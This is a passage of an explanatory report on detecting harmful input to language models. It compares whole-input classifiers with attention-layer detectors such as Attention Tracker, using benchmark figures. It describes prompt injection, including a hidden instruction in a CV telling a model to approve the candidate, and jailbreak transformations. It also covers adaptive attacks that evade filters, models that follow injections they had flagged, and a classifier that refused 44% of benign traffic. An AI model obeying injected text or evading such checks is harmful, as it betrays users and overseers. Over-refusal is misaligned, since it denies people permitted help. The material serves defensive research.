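# Layered detection of harmful input to large language models: screening the whole input and checking attention layers

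## What the two checks look at, and how they can err

Layered detection of harmful input protects a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one short piece at a time, by running automatic checks at two levels on what users and outside sources send it. A whole-input screen is a classifier that reads the full text sent to the model and gives it one risk score. An attention-layer check is a detector that reads numbers from the model's attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text, while the model processes that text. Both checks are guardrails, a term Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use for the policies, filters and classifiers that constrain a model in use. The paper sorts detectors by whether they examine the input, the output or the model's inner state.

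### From a request to the first output token

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's application that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The application joins the recruiter's instruction and the CV into a single prompt, and the model enforces no boundary between the two.

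The whole-input screen reads this joined text. Meta publishes a small classifier for this purpose. According to its documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the classifier takes a plain string and labels it "benign" or "malicious". It can read 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning each. The screen therefore covers all of the text but may need several passes. The version of the text it receives also matters. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of detection on web pages, found that a model can miss an attack in one representation of a page and detect it in another. For the CV, the screen has to read what the model will read, including hidden passages.

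If the screen lets the request through, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and the guarded model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, a small network that works on each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws the first output token using these probabilities.

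The attention-layer check examines the model after tokenization and before the first output token. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that a score available before generation can be used to block the prompt before the model answers or uses a tool, while a score that depends on response tokens can only support monitoring or a late intervention.

### Attention, and three signals that share its name

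An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a query vector, and for each position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key vector. The product of query and key is a measure of how relevant position *j* is to position *i* for that head. A function called softmax converts these products into shares:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad q_i = x_i W_Q, \quad k_j = x_j W_K$$

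Here *x* is the vector at a position as the layer receives it (leaving aside a normalizing step), *W_Q* and *W_K* are matrices that the model learned in training, and *d_h* is the length of the query and key vectors. The shares are the attention weights. They are all positive, and for each token they sum to 1. The head then uses them to mix a further set of vectors, the values, and the block adds the results of all its heads to the vector already at position *i*:

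$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i$$

Researchers call the running total on the right the residual stream. The feed-forward block adds its output to this total, and the next layer starts from the new sum.

Writers use "attention-based" for detectors that examine quite different terms in these two lines. The attention weights, *a*, show where a head reads from. The head output, *o*, is what the head writes. The residual-stream activation, *x*, is the original token vector plus everything that all the heads and feed-forward blocks have written so far.

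An attention weight alone does not show how much a position contributes to a head's output, because the contribution also depends on the length of the position's value vector. Suppose a head's scaled products for a token and three positions are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors have lengths of 0.2, 1 and 1, the weighted vectors have lengths of about 0.13, 0.24 and 0.09, so the second position contributes most. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this objection to analyses that use weights alone, and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead.

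Attention heads commonly give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, almost regardless of what it is. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the rule that weights must sum to 1. When nothing earlier in the text is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always present. This attention carries little information. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector is three to ten times smaller than a typical one in the same head. A detector that adds up raw weights over the opening of a prompt, where an application usually puts its own instructions, will count this default attention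 along with any real use of the instructions. It can still work, since it only needs a number that differs between harmful and benign inputs, but a high weight is poor evidence of what influenced the answer.

Head outputs avoid this problem because they include the size and direction of what a head contributes. For example, in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) score a head by how far its output at the end of the user's instruction points in a direction associated with refusal. Residual-stream activations are broader still, combining attention results with feed-forward results. Whatever a component writes there stays available to all later layers, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) notes, and a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) can detect it. But because the probe reads both kinds of results, its success is only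 weak evidence about attention itself.

The two checks are also easy to confuse because many text classifiers contain attention layers. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the larger version of the classifier above, is based on mDeBERTa, a small language model of the same general family, according to its model card. It is still a whole-input screen, because it has its own tokenizer and weights and would return the same score for the CV whichever model the recruiter was using. An attention-layer check uses internal numbers as its evidence, taken from the guarded model or from a small stand-in that processes the same prompt.

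### Kinds of harmful input

A plain harmful request is an open request for help that the model should refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give such help anyway. *SoK* (2026), a study of robustness to jailbreaks, represents a jailbreak prompt as *T*(*P*), where *P* is a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and *T* is a transformation of it. To judge whether the jailbreak worked, an evaluator compares the response with the original *P*, because the transformed text may no longer show the intent clearly. A whole-input screen receives only the transformed text, so it has to judge the input without seeing *P*.

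Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in data, such as a web page or an email, to try to replace the user's task. In the recruiter's case, the user is the victim, not the attacker, and the injected instruction to approve a candidate would be harmless if the recruiter had typed it. Sources differ on whether the term includes jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a widely used reference from a software-security foundation, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Meta lists the two separately. Comparing published detection rates therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

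The distinction matters because each kind leaves different evidence. Meta states that Prompt Guard 2 flags prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are potentially harmful. A plain request for dangerous information makes no such attempt, so the classifier isn't meant to catch it. A classifier trained to recognize dangerous topics, on the other hand, would not flag the sentence in the CV. Checks inside the model have a similar limit. A detector that measures whether attention has moved from the user's instruction to a competing one can be applied to an injection, but not to a plain harmful request, which contains only one instruction. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) therefore has separate yes-or-no questions for whether untrusted text tries to redirect the task, whether an input tries to bypass safeguards, and whether a response contains harmful content.

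*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how large such a gap can be in three released injection detectors, two of them from the Prompt Guard 2 family. The test instructions were placed in emails and tables. Some inserted scams or misinformation, while others only changed how the model would respond, such as by making it answer in another language. All three detectors confidently passed the second kind. A controlled comparison suggested that this happened because the scores depended on harmful wording rather than on the presence of an injected instruction. Across all the test sets, the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of about 1% or less. These are three small classifiers, and the blind spot concerns one kind of threat, but the finding bears on any layered design. If the second check receives only the requests that the first found borderline, it will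 never receive these attacks.

### Errors of one check and errors of the system

A check that answers yes or no has four possible outcomes.

| | The check flags the request | The check passes the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct detection | Miss by this check |
| **Benign request** | False alarm | Correct pass |

A check's recall is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign requests it flags. If a check flags 180 of 200 harmful requests and 100 of 10,000 benign ones, its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. More than a third of its flags are still wrong, because there are far more benign requests than harmful ones.

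Most checks produce a score and flag inputs that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate but can't reduce either, so neither figure means much without the other. Biswas sets each detector's threshold at the score that 99% of a set of benign prompts stay below, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. Researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign request. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it can hide large differences at the threshold an operator would use. On Meta's own private English benchmark, AUROC rose only from 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard to 0.998 for its successor of the same size, while recall at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

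False alarms often come from hard benign prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. A CV from a security engineer who has worked on prompt injection is a likely example. Biswas includes a public set of 339 benign prompts that contain words typical of injections, solely to count false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, even detectors with good overall scores rejected many benign pages.

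A false alarm is an error by one check, while a false refusal, the error that users notice, is a benign request that the whole system blocks. Suppose the screen flags the engineer's CV but the attention-layer check finds nothing unusual. If the system blocks only when both checks raise a flag, the recruiter gets an answer and the false alarm has only used some computing time. If the system blocks when either check raises a flag, the false alarm becomes a false refusal. The blocking rule also affects missed attacks, which are harmful requests that the whole system lets through. When both checks must agree, a miss by either one lets the attack through.

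### What the inside of the model can show, and what looking costs

An attention-layer check can provide evidence of how a particular model processed the input, which an outside classifier could only estimate. It adds no facts about the request itself, because the model's internal state while it reads the prompt follows from the input and the model's weights. Designers have to decide whether the evidence improves decisions enough to justify collecting it.

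Gupta and Tembey ran the most direct test, using five internal-state methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 benign prompts in the same template. They then separated the attacks that the model followed from those it did not. On Qwen, a detector based on attention weights reached an AUROC of 0.949 on successful attacks but only 0.691 on unsuccessful ones. A residual-stream probe trained to recognize the presence of an injection scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on unsuccessful ones. The ordering was the same on Gemma. The attention detector thus appears to measure something closer to whether injected text is steering the model, and the probe something closer to whether such text is present. The exact values may not carry over, because the methods were adapted from published ones and the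 template marked the boundary between task and data more clearly than real traffic might.

A text classifier has no access to the first of these quantities. Whether an operator wants it depends on the operator's policy. Ignoring an attack that the model did not follow does no harm on that occasion, but an operator trying to trace attackers would still want to know about it.

There is also evidence that a model can detect an attack and still comply. Across the fifteen models that *BrowseSafe++* tested for both detection and compliance, 74.15% of the cases in which a model followed an injection involved one that the same model had flagged in a separate detection test. For jailbreaks, Yin and colleagues found that activity associated with refusal remained substantial in the middle layers even when the model complied. Their main analysis uses 378 successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176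 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both small models by current standards. If the pattern holds more widely, a detector could use information that the model has but does not act on.

The first limitation of an attention-layer check is that it needs white-box access to the guarded model, meaning access to its parameters and architecture. Hong and colleagues distinguish this from black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, and gray-box access, which adds limited signals such as token probabilities. They apply the terms to attackers, but the same distinctions apply to defenders. Gupta and Tembey consider white-box access realistic for an operator running an open-weight model. A company that rents a model through an API would normally have to use a stand-in model and infer from its attention what the rented model is likely to do.

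The second drawback of an internal check is the computation it requires. A whole-input screen can stop a request before the large model processes any of it, but an internal check can run only after the guarded model or its stand-in has processed at least part of the prompt.

The third drawback of the attention check is maintenance, because the useful layers and heads differ from model to model. Yin and colleagues chose layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2 as the layers where the refusal direction was clearest. An operator who replaces the guarded model has to find the useful layers and heads again and set new thresholds, while a whole-input screen will run as before.

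## Screening the whole input

A whole-input screen is usually the first check on a request, and it runs on all of an application's traffic. To build one, an operator writes a policy, collects examples of what it forbids and allows, decides which text to score, and trains or picks a classifier to score it. The policy comes first because it determines the labels on the training examples, and the classifier can only learn the distinctions in those labels.

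### From a policy to a score

Guard models, which are separate language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, have published policies that differ more than their headings suggest. Meta's model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists fourteen hazard categories, while the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists nine. The Qwen policy counts an ordinary insult as an unethical act, while Llama Guard's hate category covers only content that demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The two models can therefore label the same message differently and both be correct under their own policies.

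A policy also needs to specify what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built around a "constitution" of written rules. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and permit explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers found that listing permitted topics was essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

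The operator then collects harmful examples and benign ones that resemble them. If all the harmful examples mention explosives and none of the benign ones do, the classifier will learn to flag the word. The Qwen team paired an unsafe prompt about making a bomb with a safe one about making a cake, so that the model would not treat the verb as a sign of harm. Those prompts share a sentence form but not a topic, so the operator also needs benign examples on the harmful topic to teach the classifier to tell bomb-making from the history of bombs.

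Few operators can write enough training examples by hand. The Qwen team used 1.19 million samples, many of them synthetic, and labeled much of the set by votes among larger Qwen models. Anthropic prompted a model without harmlessness training to write questions and answers for each category, then varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples, its model began to pass some borderline prompts that it had previously flagged. The mix of safe and unsafe examples thus acts as a kind of threshold that the operator can't adjust after training.

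Which text to score depends on the application. Scoring only the last message takes the least compute, but the message's meaning may depend on what came before. Qwen3Guard takes in the conversation as context and judges the user's latest message. Retrieved documents also need to be scored separately, because a classifier that receives the recruiter's message and the CV as one string cannot reliably tell who wrote which part.

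The output should be a score, not just a verdict, so that the operator can adjust the threshold and pick out close cases for a second check. Llama Guard 4 generates its verdict as text, but an operator who runs the model can use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" as the score. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), so the labels alone offer two settings.

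A score is easier to use if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guard models on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label of 0 or 1. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying prompts and responses but ranked worse on this measure. The paper introduces a competing model that scored better, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

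### Three kinds of classifier

The screens that need the least compute, such as Prompt Guard 2, look for the wording of attacks. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains why Meta restricted Prompt Guard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques. The first Prompt Guard also tried to catch text that steers a model toward a different goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user or the application wanted. Explicit jailbreaks are easier to detect because attackers tend to reuse the same phrases and formats.

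Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. On Meta's private English benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the smaller version caught 88.7% of attacks, about nine percentage points less than the larger. The smaller version took 19.3 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100 GPU, and the larger took 92.4. The smaller version's performance drops more in other languages. On a machine-translated copy of the benchmark, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.995 for the larger.

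Guard models are far bigger and classify content against a list of harms. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text and runs on a single GPU. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard comes in versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion and supports 119 languages and dialects. All three can label both prompts and responses. Most guard models use fixed categories, but *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists a 20-billion-parameter guard based on OpenAI's gpt-oss that accepts an operator's own categories and returns an explanation with each label.

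These models remain the usual points of comparison. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *PGuard* (2026) both compare Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard with detectors that draw on the guarded model itself.

A newer version of a guard model can be less accurate than the one it replaces. Researchers often compare guard models by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and is high only when both are high. In the Qwen team's tests on English prompts, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 out of 100, while Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4. *RealGuard* (2026) also reports a lower F1 for version 4 on harmful requests, 65.5 compared with 68.8 for version 3, with recall of about 63% for both. An operator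 who moves from version 3 to version 4 gains image support but may lose some accuracy on text.

In the Qwen tests, WildGuard averaged 85.8 and the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0. The Qwen3Guard figure uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator can't make that choice for live traffic. In either mode alone, the model averages about 86, level with WildGuard. The gap between modes also shows how much a result depends on the benchmark's policy. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot messages, the model's F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode.

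Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 are a third kind, language models fine-tuned on data that the operator generates from its written policy. The input classifier reads the entire input inside a template that describes the task. A separate output classifier scores the response token by token and can stop it partway. The first version, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded that same model against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a domain. After an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), no report contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

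That system also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and fine-tuned the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a test set about chemical weapons, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. The classifiers raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The paid attackers never targeted this version, so the long human test does not show that a system with such a low refusal rate can resist them.

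Anthropic also tested the input classifier separately on a sample of the attackers' prompts. About 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers, so most of the gain came from screening the input. A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, combines text classifiers with probes.

| Kind | What it reads | Size | Reported cost |
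|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of attack wording (Prompt Guard 2) | User messages and tool results, 512 tokens at a time | 22 or 86 million parameters | 19 or 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens on an A100 |
| Guard model (Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard) | Prompts and responses; also images in Llama Guard 4 | 0.6 to 12 billion parameters | A single GPU for Llama Guard 4 |
| Classifier trained from a constitution (Anthropic, 2025) | The entire input, with a second classifier for the output | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.7% more computation for both classifiers in the later version |

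### Six filters on the same prompts

Developers mostly test their classifiers on benchmarks they choose themselves, so a comparison on shared prompts is useful. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, merged five public datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a benign prompt on the same topic. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to the harmful prompts against seven language models and recorded what six filters detected in the inputs and outputs.

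One of the filters is o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers prompted to act as a detector. Another, GradSafe, examines gradients inside a language model, so it isn't a text screen in the sense used here. In the table below, the jailbreak columns cover inputs for the eight methods that the researchers ran against GPT-4-Turbo, and the last two columns cover the original prompts without any jailbreak.

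| Filter | Jailbreaks detected, average | Jailbreaks detected, worst method | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Benign counterparts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 57% | 1% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 39% | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | over 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 69% | 24% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 40% | 0% | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 97% | 93% | 99% | 14% |

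The study concludes that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak it tested. Prompt Guard's results don't support this conclusion, because it also flagged every benign prompt. They also don't show how well Prompt Guard 2 works, since Meta redesigned it to reduce false alarms. The conclusion is based mainly on o3, which detected at least 93% of inputs for every method but also flagged 14% of the benign counterparts. o3 was also slow and expensive, taking more than 250 times as long as Llama Guard and costing about one US cent per sample.

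Small differences in the last column mean little, because a figure in the same paper implies false-positive rates of about 10% for Llama Guard and 2% for GradSafe, while the table lists 6% and 12%. The kind of error is clearer than the exact rate. For example, filters flagged a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, and prompts related to physical harm made up the largest group of false alarms. These benign prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

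Xin and colleagues also report that attacks which avoid detection tend to lose effectiveness. If this held generally, a screen would weaken even the attacks it missed, but their results support only a limited version of the claim. Against GPT-4o, the method that the OpenAI filter detected least often, in 10% of inputs, succeeded in 71% of cases, the second-highest rate of the eight methods.

A small follow-up tested the claim more directly, using one attack method, the OpenAI filter and a 7-billion-parameter target model. The attack succeeded in 97.6% of cases without the filter and 28.4% with it. When the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, success rose to 88.3%, about nine percentage points below the unfiltered rate. The average number of attempts rose from 2.03 to 3.42, which required some extra computation. A filter's score against standard attacks is therefore a poor guide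 to how well it will work against someone who knows which filter is in use.

### What a text screen catches and what it misses

Text screens work best on explicit requests. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of short, openly harmful prompts. It reached only 51.3 on ToxicChat, partly because that dataset follows a different policy. Text screens also do well on widely reused attack wording, which Prompt Guard 2 targets. This sensitivity to wording also causes false alarms. On NotInject, a set of benign prompts containing words typical of injections, *Safety Reconstructed* found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged more prompts as the number of these words rose.

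Some requests are harmful only when several parts of the text are read together, so a classifier that responds to individual phrases may miss them. One method in the study by Xin and colleagues splits requests this way. Llama Guard flagged 62% of those inputs on GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 96% of the plain harmful prompts. Scanning a long input in segments can cause the same problem, because the classifier never scores passages from different segments together. A classifier on the output catches some of these requests, since the combined meaning may be clear in the answer.

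Similarly, each message in a conversation may look harmless while the whole exchange moves toward something the policy forbids, so a screen that scores only the last message lacks the evidence to detect it. The simplest remedy is to give the classifier the entire transcript, but the computation required for attention grows with the square of the transcript's length. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, each layer has to compare 6,144 tokens with one another, or about 37.7 million pairs.

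*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with a detector that works at two levels. A small language model first encodes each turn separately, which takes about 1.6 million pairs per layer for the same conversation. It produces a summary vector for the turn and a vector for each token. A second, four-layer network then compares the summaries in order to find patterns such as gradual escalation, and can look back at individual tokens in any turn. The detector gives a single score for the conversation up to the latest user message. This is a whole-input screen because the attention layers belong to the detector, not to the model it protects.

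The researchers, who work at the security company Zscaler, trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose models in the comparison, caught 78.3% with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given at most the last four turns caught 36.2%.

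Training on similar data probably explains part of this lead. Zscaler assembled both the training set and the benchmark, partly from synthetic conversations, although it removed overlapping ones. A simplified version of the detector, which averages the turn summaries and ignores their order, still caught 75.6% of the jailbreaks, almost as many as Opus 4.7. Comparing this version with the full detector is more informative, because both used the same encoder for individual turns. Modelling how turns relate raised recall by about 16 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate from 4.6% to 2.8%.

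The detector keeps only the most recent 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each. Some multi-turn attacks don't need such a detector, however. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 96% of the inputs from one multi-turn method on GPT-4-Turbo. Whether a general guard model is enough depends on how openly the harmful aim appears in the text it receives.

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or an email account. A screen that runs once on the user's request can't catch an instruction that arrives later in a tool's result, so the operator has to run it again whenever new text enters the model's context. Even then, the screen may miss an instruction that contains no attack wording and is harmful only because it conflicts with the user's task. Meta dropped detection of this kind of instruction from Prompt Guard 2.

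Chennabasappa and colleagues tested two guardrails on recorded runs of ten models from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. Without a guardrail, injected instructions succeeded in 17.6% of cases and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. Scanning user messages and tool results with Prompt Guard 2 lowered attack success to 7.5% and left task completion almost unchanged at 47.0%. All the runs used the same style of injection, and the researchers warn that Prompt Guard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks. The second tool, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request. By itself, it lowered attack success to 2.9%, but task completion fell to 43.1%. Using both tools lowered attack success to 1.75%, with 42.7% of tasks completed.

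## Checking where the model's attention goes

A whole-input screen can miss an injected instruction that contains no attack wording, such as the sentence hidden in the recruiter's CV. An attention-layer check tests for that sentence's effect on the model. If the model is about to follow the hidden sentence, some attention heads that normally attend to the recruiter's instruction should attend to the hidden sentence instead. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Attention Tracker*, and two groups re-tested it in October 2026.

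### How Attention Tracker works

The detector needs an input that divides into a trusted instruction and untrusted data. In the recruiter's case, the instruction asks the model to score the CV, and the data is the CV itself. The detector reads attention weights at the last token of the prompt, because the model uses the vector at that position to choose its first output token. For head *h* in layer *l*, it adds up the weights that the last token gives to the tokens of the instruction *I*:

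$$A^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} a_i^{l,h}$$

This sum is the head's instruction share. Hung and colleagues observed that the share drops in some heads when the data contains an injection, and named this the distraction effect.

Most heads don't show the effect clearly, so the first step is to find those that do. The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and gave them to the model as data, under an instruction to say a certain word. They then made an attack version of each sentence by adding a simple command to ignore the instruction and say something else. These runs give every head a mean share and a standard deviation on normal inputs (*μ_N* and *σ_N*) and on attacks (*μ_A* and *σ_A*). The detector keeps a head if

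$$\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\,\sigma_A$$

where *k* is 4 by default. Suppose a head's share averages 0.62 on normal inputs with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.21 on attacks with a standard deviation of 0.03. The left side is 0.46 and the right side is 0.33, so the head passes. A head whose share falls from 0.50 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in both cases, fails the test because 0.26 is less than 0.54. Its average drops, but individual inputs vary too much for the drop to be reliable.

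The operator does this once for each model. For every new request, the detector averages the shares of the kept heads to get a focus score, and flags the request if the score is below a threshold. Suppose three heads passed the test and their shares on an ordinary CV are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48, for a focus score of 0.55. On the CV with the hidden sentence, the shares fall to 0.21, 0.18 and 0.15, for a score of 0.18. Any threshold between 0.18 and 0.55 separates these two, but ordinary CVs vary, so the operator has to choose it from many examples. A threshold of 0.35, for instance, would wrongly flag a harmless CV that scores 0.33.

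The published code doesn't quite follow this formula. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports that the code divides the instruction share by the combined attention on the instruction and the data. This ratio leaves out attention to anything else, including the default attention that many heads give to a start-of-text token. A head that gives 0.60 of its attention to that token, 0.30 to the instruction and 0.10 to the data has an instruction share of 0.30 but a ratio of 0.75. A threshold set for one version therefore won't work for the other.

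### The original results

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on five open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One dataset, Open-Prompt-Injection, combines five text tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, with four styles of injection. On its 2,000 queries, the detector's AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model. On a second dataset, from the company deepset, the AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Two trained text classifiers were less consistent. The first version of Prompt Guard scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on deepset, while a classifier from Protect AI scored 0.69 and 0.90.

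Much of this accuracy comes from selecting which heads to use. On deepset with Llama-3-8B, averaging all 1,024 heads gave an AUROC of 0.821. Setting *k* to 4 kept about three heads (0.3%) and raised the AUROC to 0.986. At *k* = 5, about one head remained and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

The deepset test is easier than it appears. Its prompts come without a trusted instruction, so the researchers supplied one, which told the model to say a string of letters. They had used almost the same instruction to find the heads. The effect carries over to other instructions, but when the researchers tried 14 different ones on a small Qwen2 model, AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979, and the instruction from the main test scored highest.

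Hung and colleagues also claimed that heads chosen using the synthetic sentences work across datasets and attack types, and that longer data lowers the focus score only slightly. Both claims matter to operators who want to set up the detector once and use it on any traffic.

### Agents and longer inputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested these claims on the same five models. They first corrected an error in the original code, which had misplaced the boundaries of the instruction by one token for four of the models. With the correction and the original kind of synthetic sentences, Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on deepset, so the basic result holds up.

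They then used three benchmarks in which an assistant or agent reads outside content. LLMail-Inject contains emails from a competition to attack a simulated email assistant, and the researchers made benign copies by having a language model remove the injections. InjecAgent covers agents that use tools. They took 51 banking and workplace messaging cases from AgentDojo and scored the step at which the agent reads the tool result containing the injection. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data.

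They also tried replacing the simple average with AttnDA, a linear discriminant classifier. AttnDA uses every head and gives each one a weight based on how well it separates attacks from normal inputs. Leaving aside a small correction term, its score is

$$g = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, f_{l,h}, \qquad w_{l,h} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where *f* is the head's share, computed as the ratio above, and a higher total is more suspicious. The head whose share fell from 0.62 to 0.21 gets a weight of −0.41/0.0025, or −164, so a low share raises the score. A head whose share rises under attack from 0.30 to 0.36, with standard deviations of 0.03, gets a weight of about +33. Attention Tracker would discard that head, because its rule keeps only heads whose share falls.

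The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers set up the detector on the artificial sentences, and "same benchmark" means they used training examples from the benchmark in question.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
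| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker is barely better than chance. On Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of benign and attacked inputs largely overlap, so a new threshold would not help. Choosing new heads from AgentDojo examples hardly helped either. Part of the reason is that in many heads, attacks on this benchmark raise the share of attention on the user's task instead of lowering it. In Qwen2-1.5B, this happened in 41.7% of heads. These heads held 27.1% of the classifier's total squared weight on AgentDojo, compared with 3.6% or less on the other datasets.

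AttnDA can use those heads, and it reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo examples. When trained on any of the other three benchmarks, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. A better classifier therefore still needs examples from the operator's own application. A more flexible classifier can even transfer worse. When Kawasaki and Lee let the Qwen2 version learn correlations between heads from AgentDojo, its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92 on AgentDojo but fell from 0.84 to 0.41 on InjecAgent.

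The AgentDojo figures are uncertain because only 51 cases were available for both training and testing. The 95% interval around AttnDA's 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, which still excludes Attention Tracker's 0.62. But after AgentDojo training, AttnDA's advantage on the other benchmarks is within the margin of error, and InjecAgent has only 16 benign cases. The agent inputs were also longer and more structured than the deepset prompts, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure.

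### Newer models and attacks that fail

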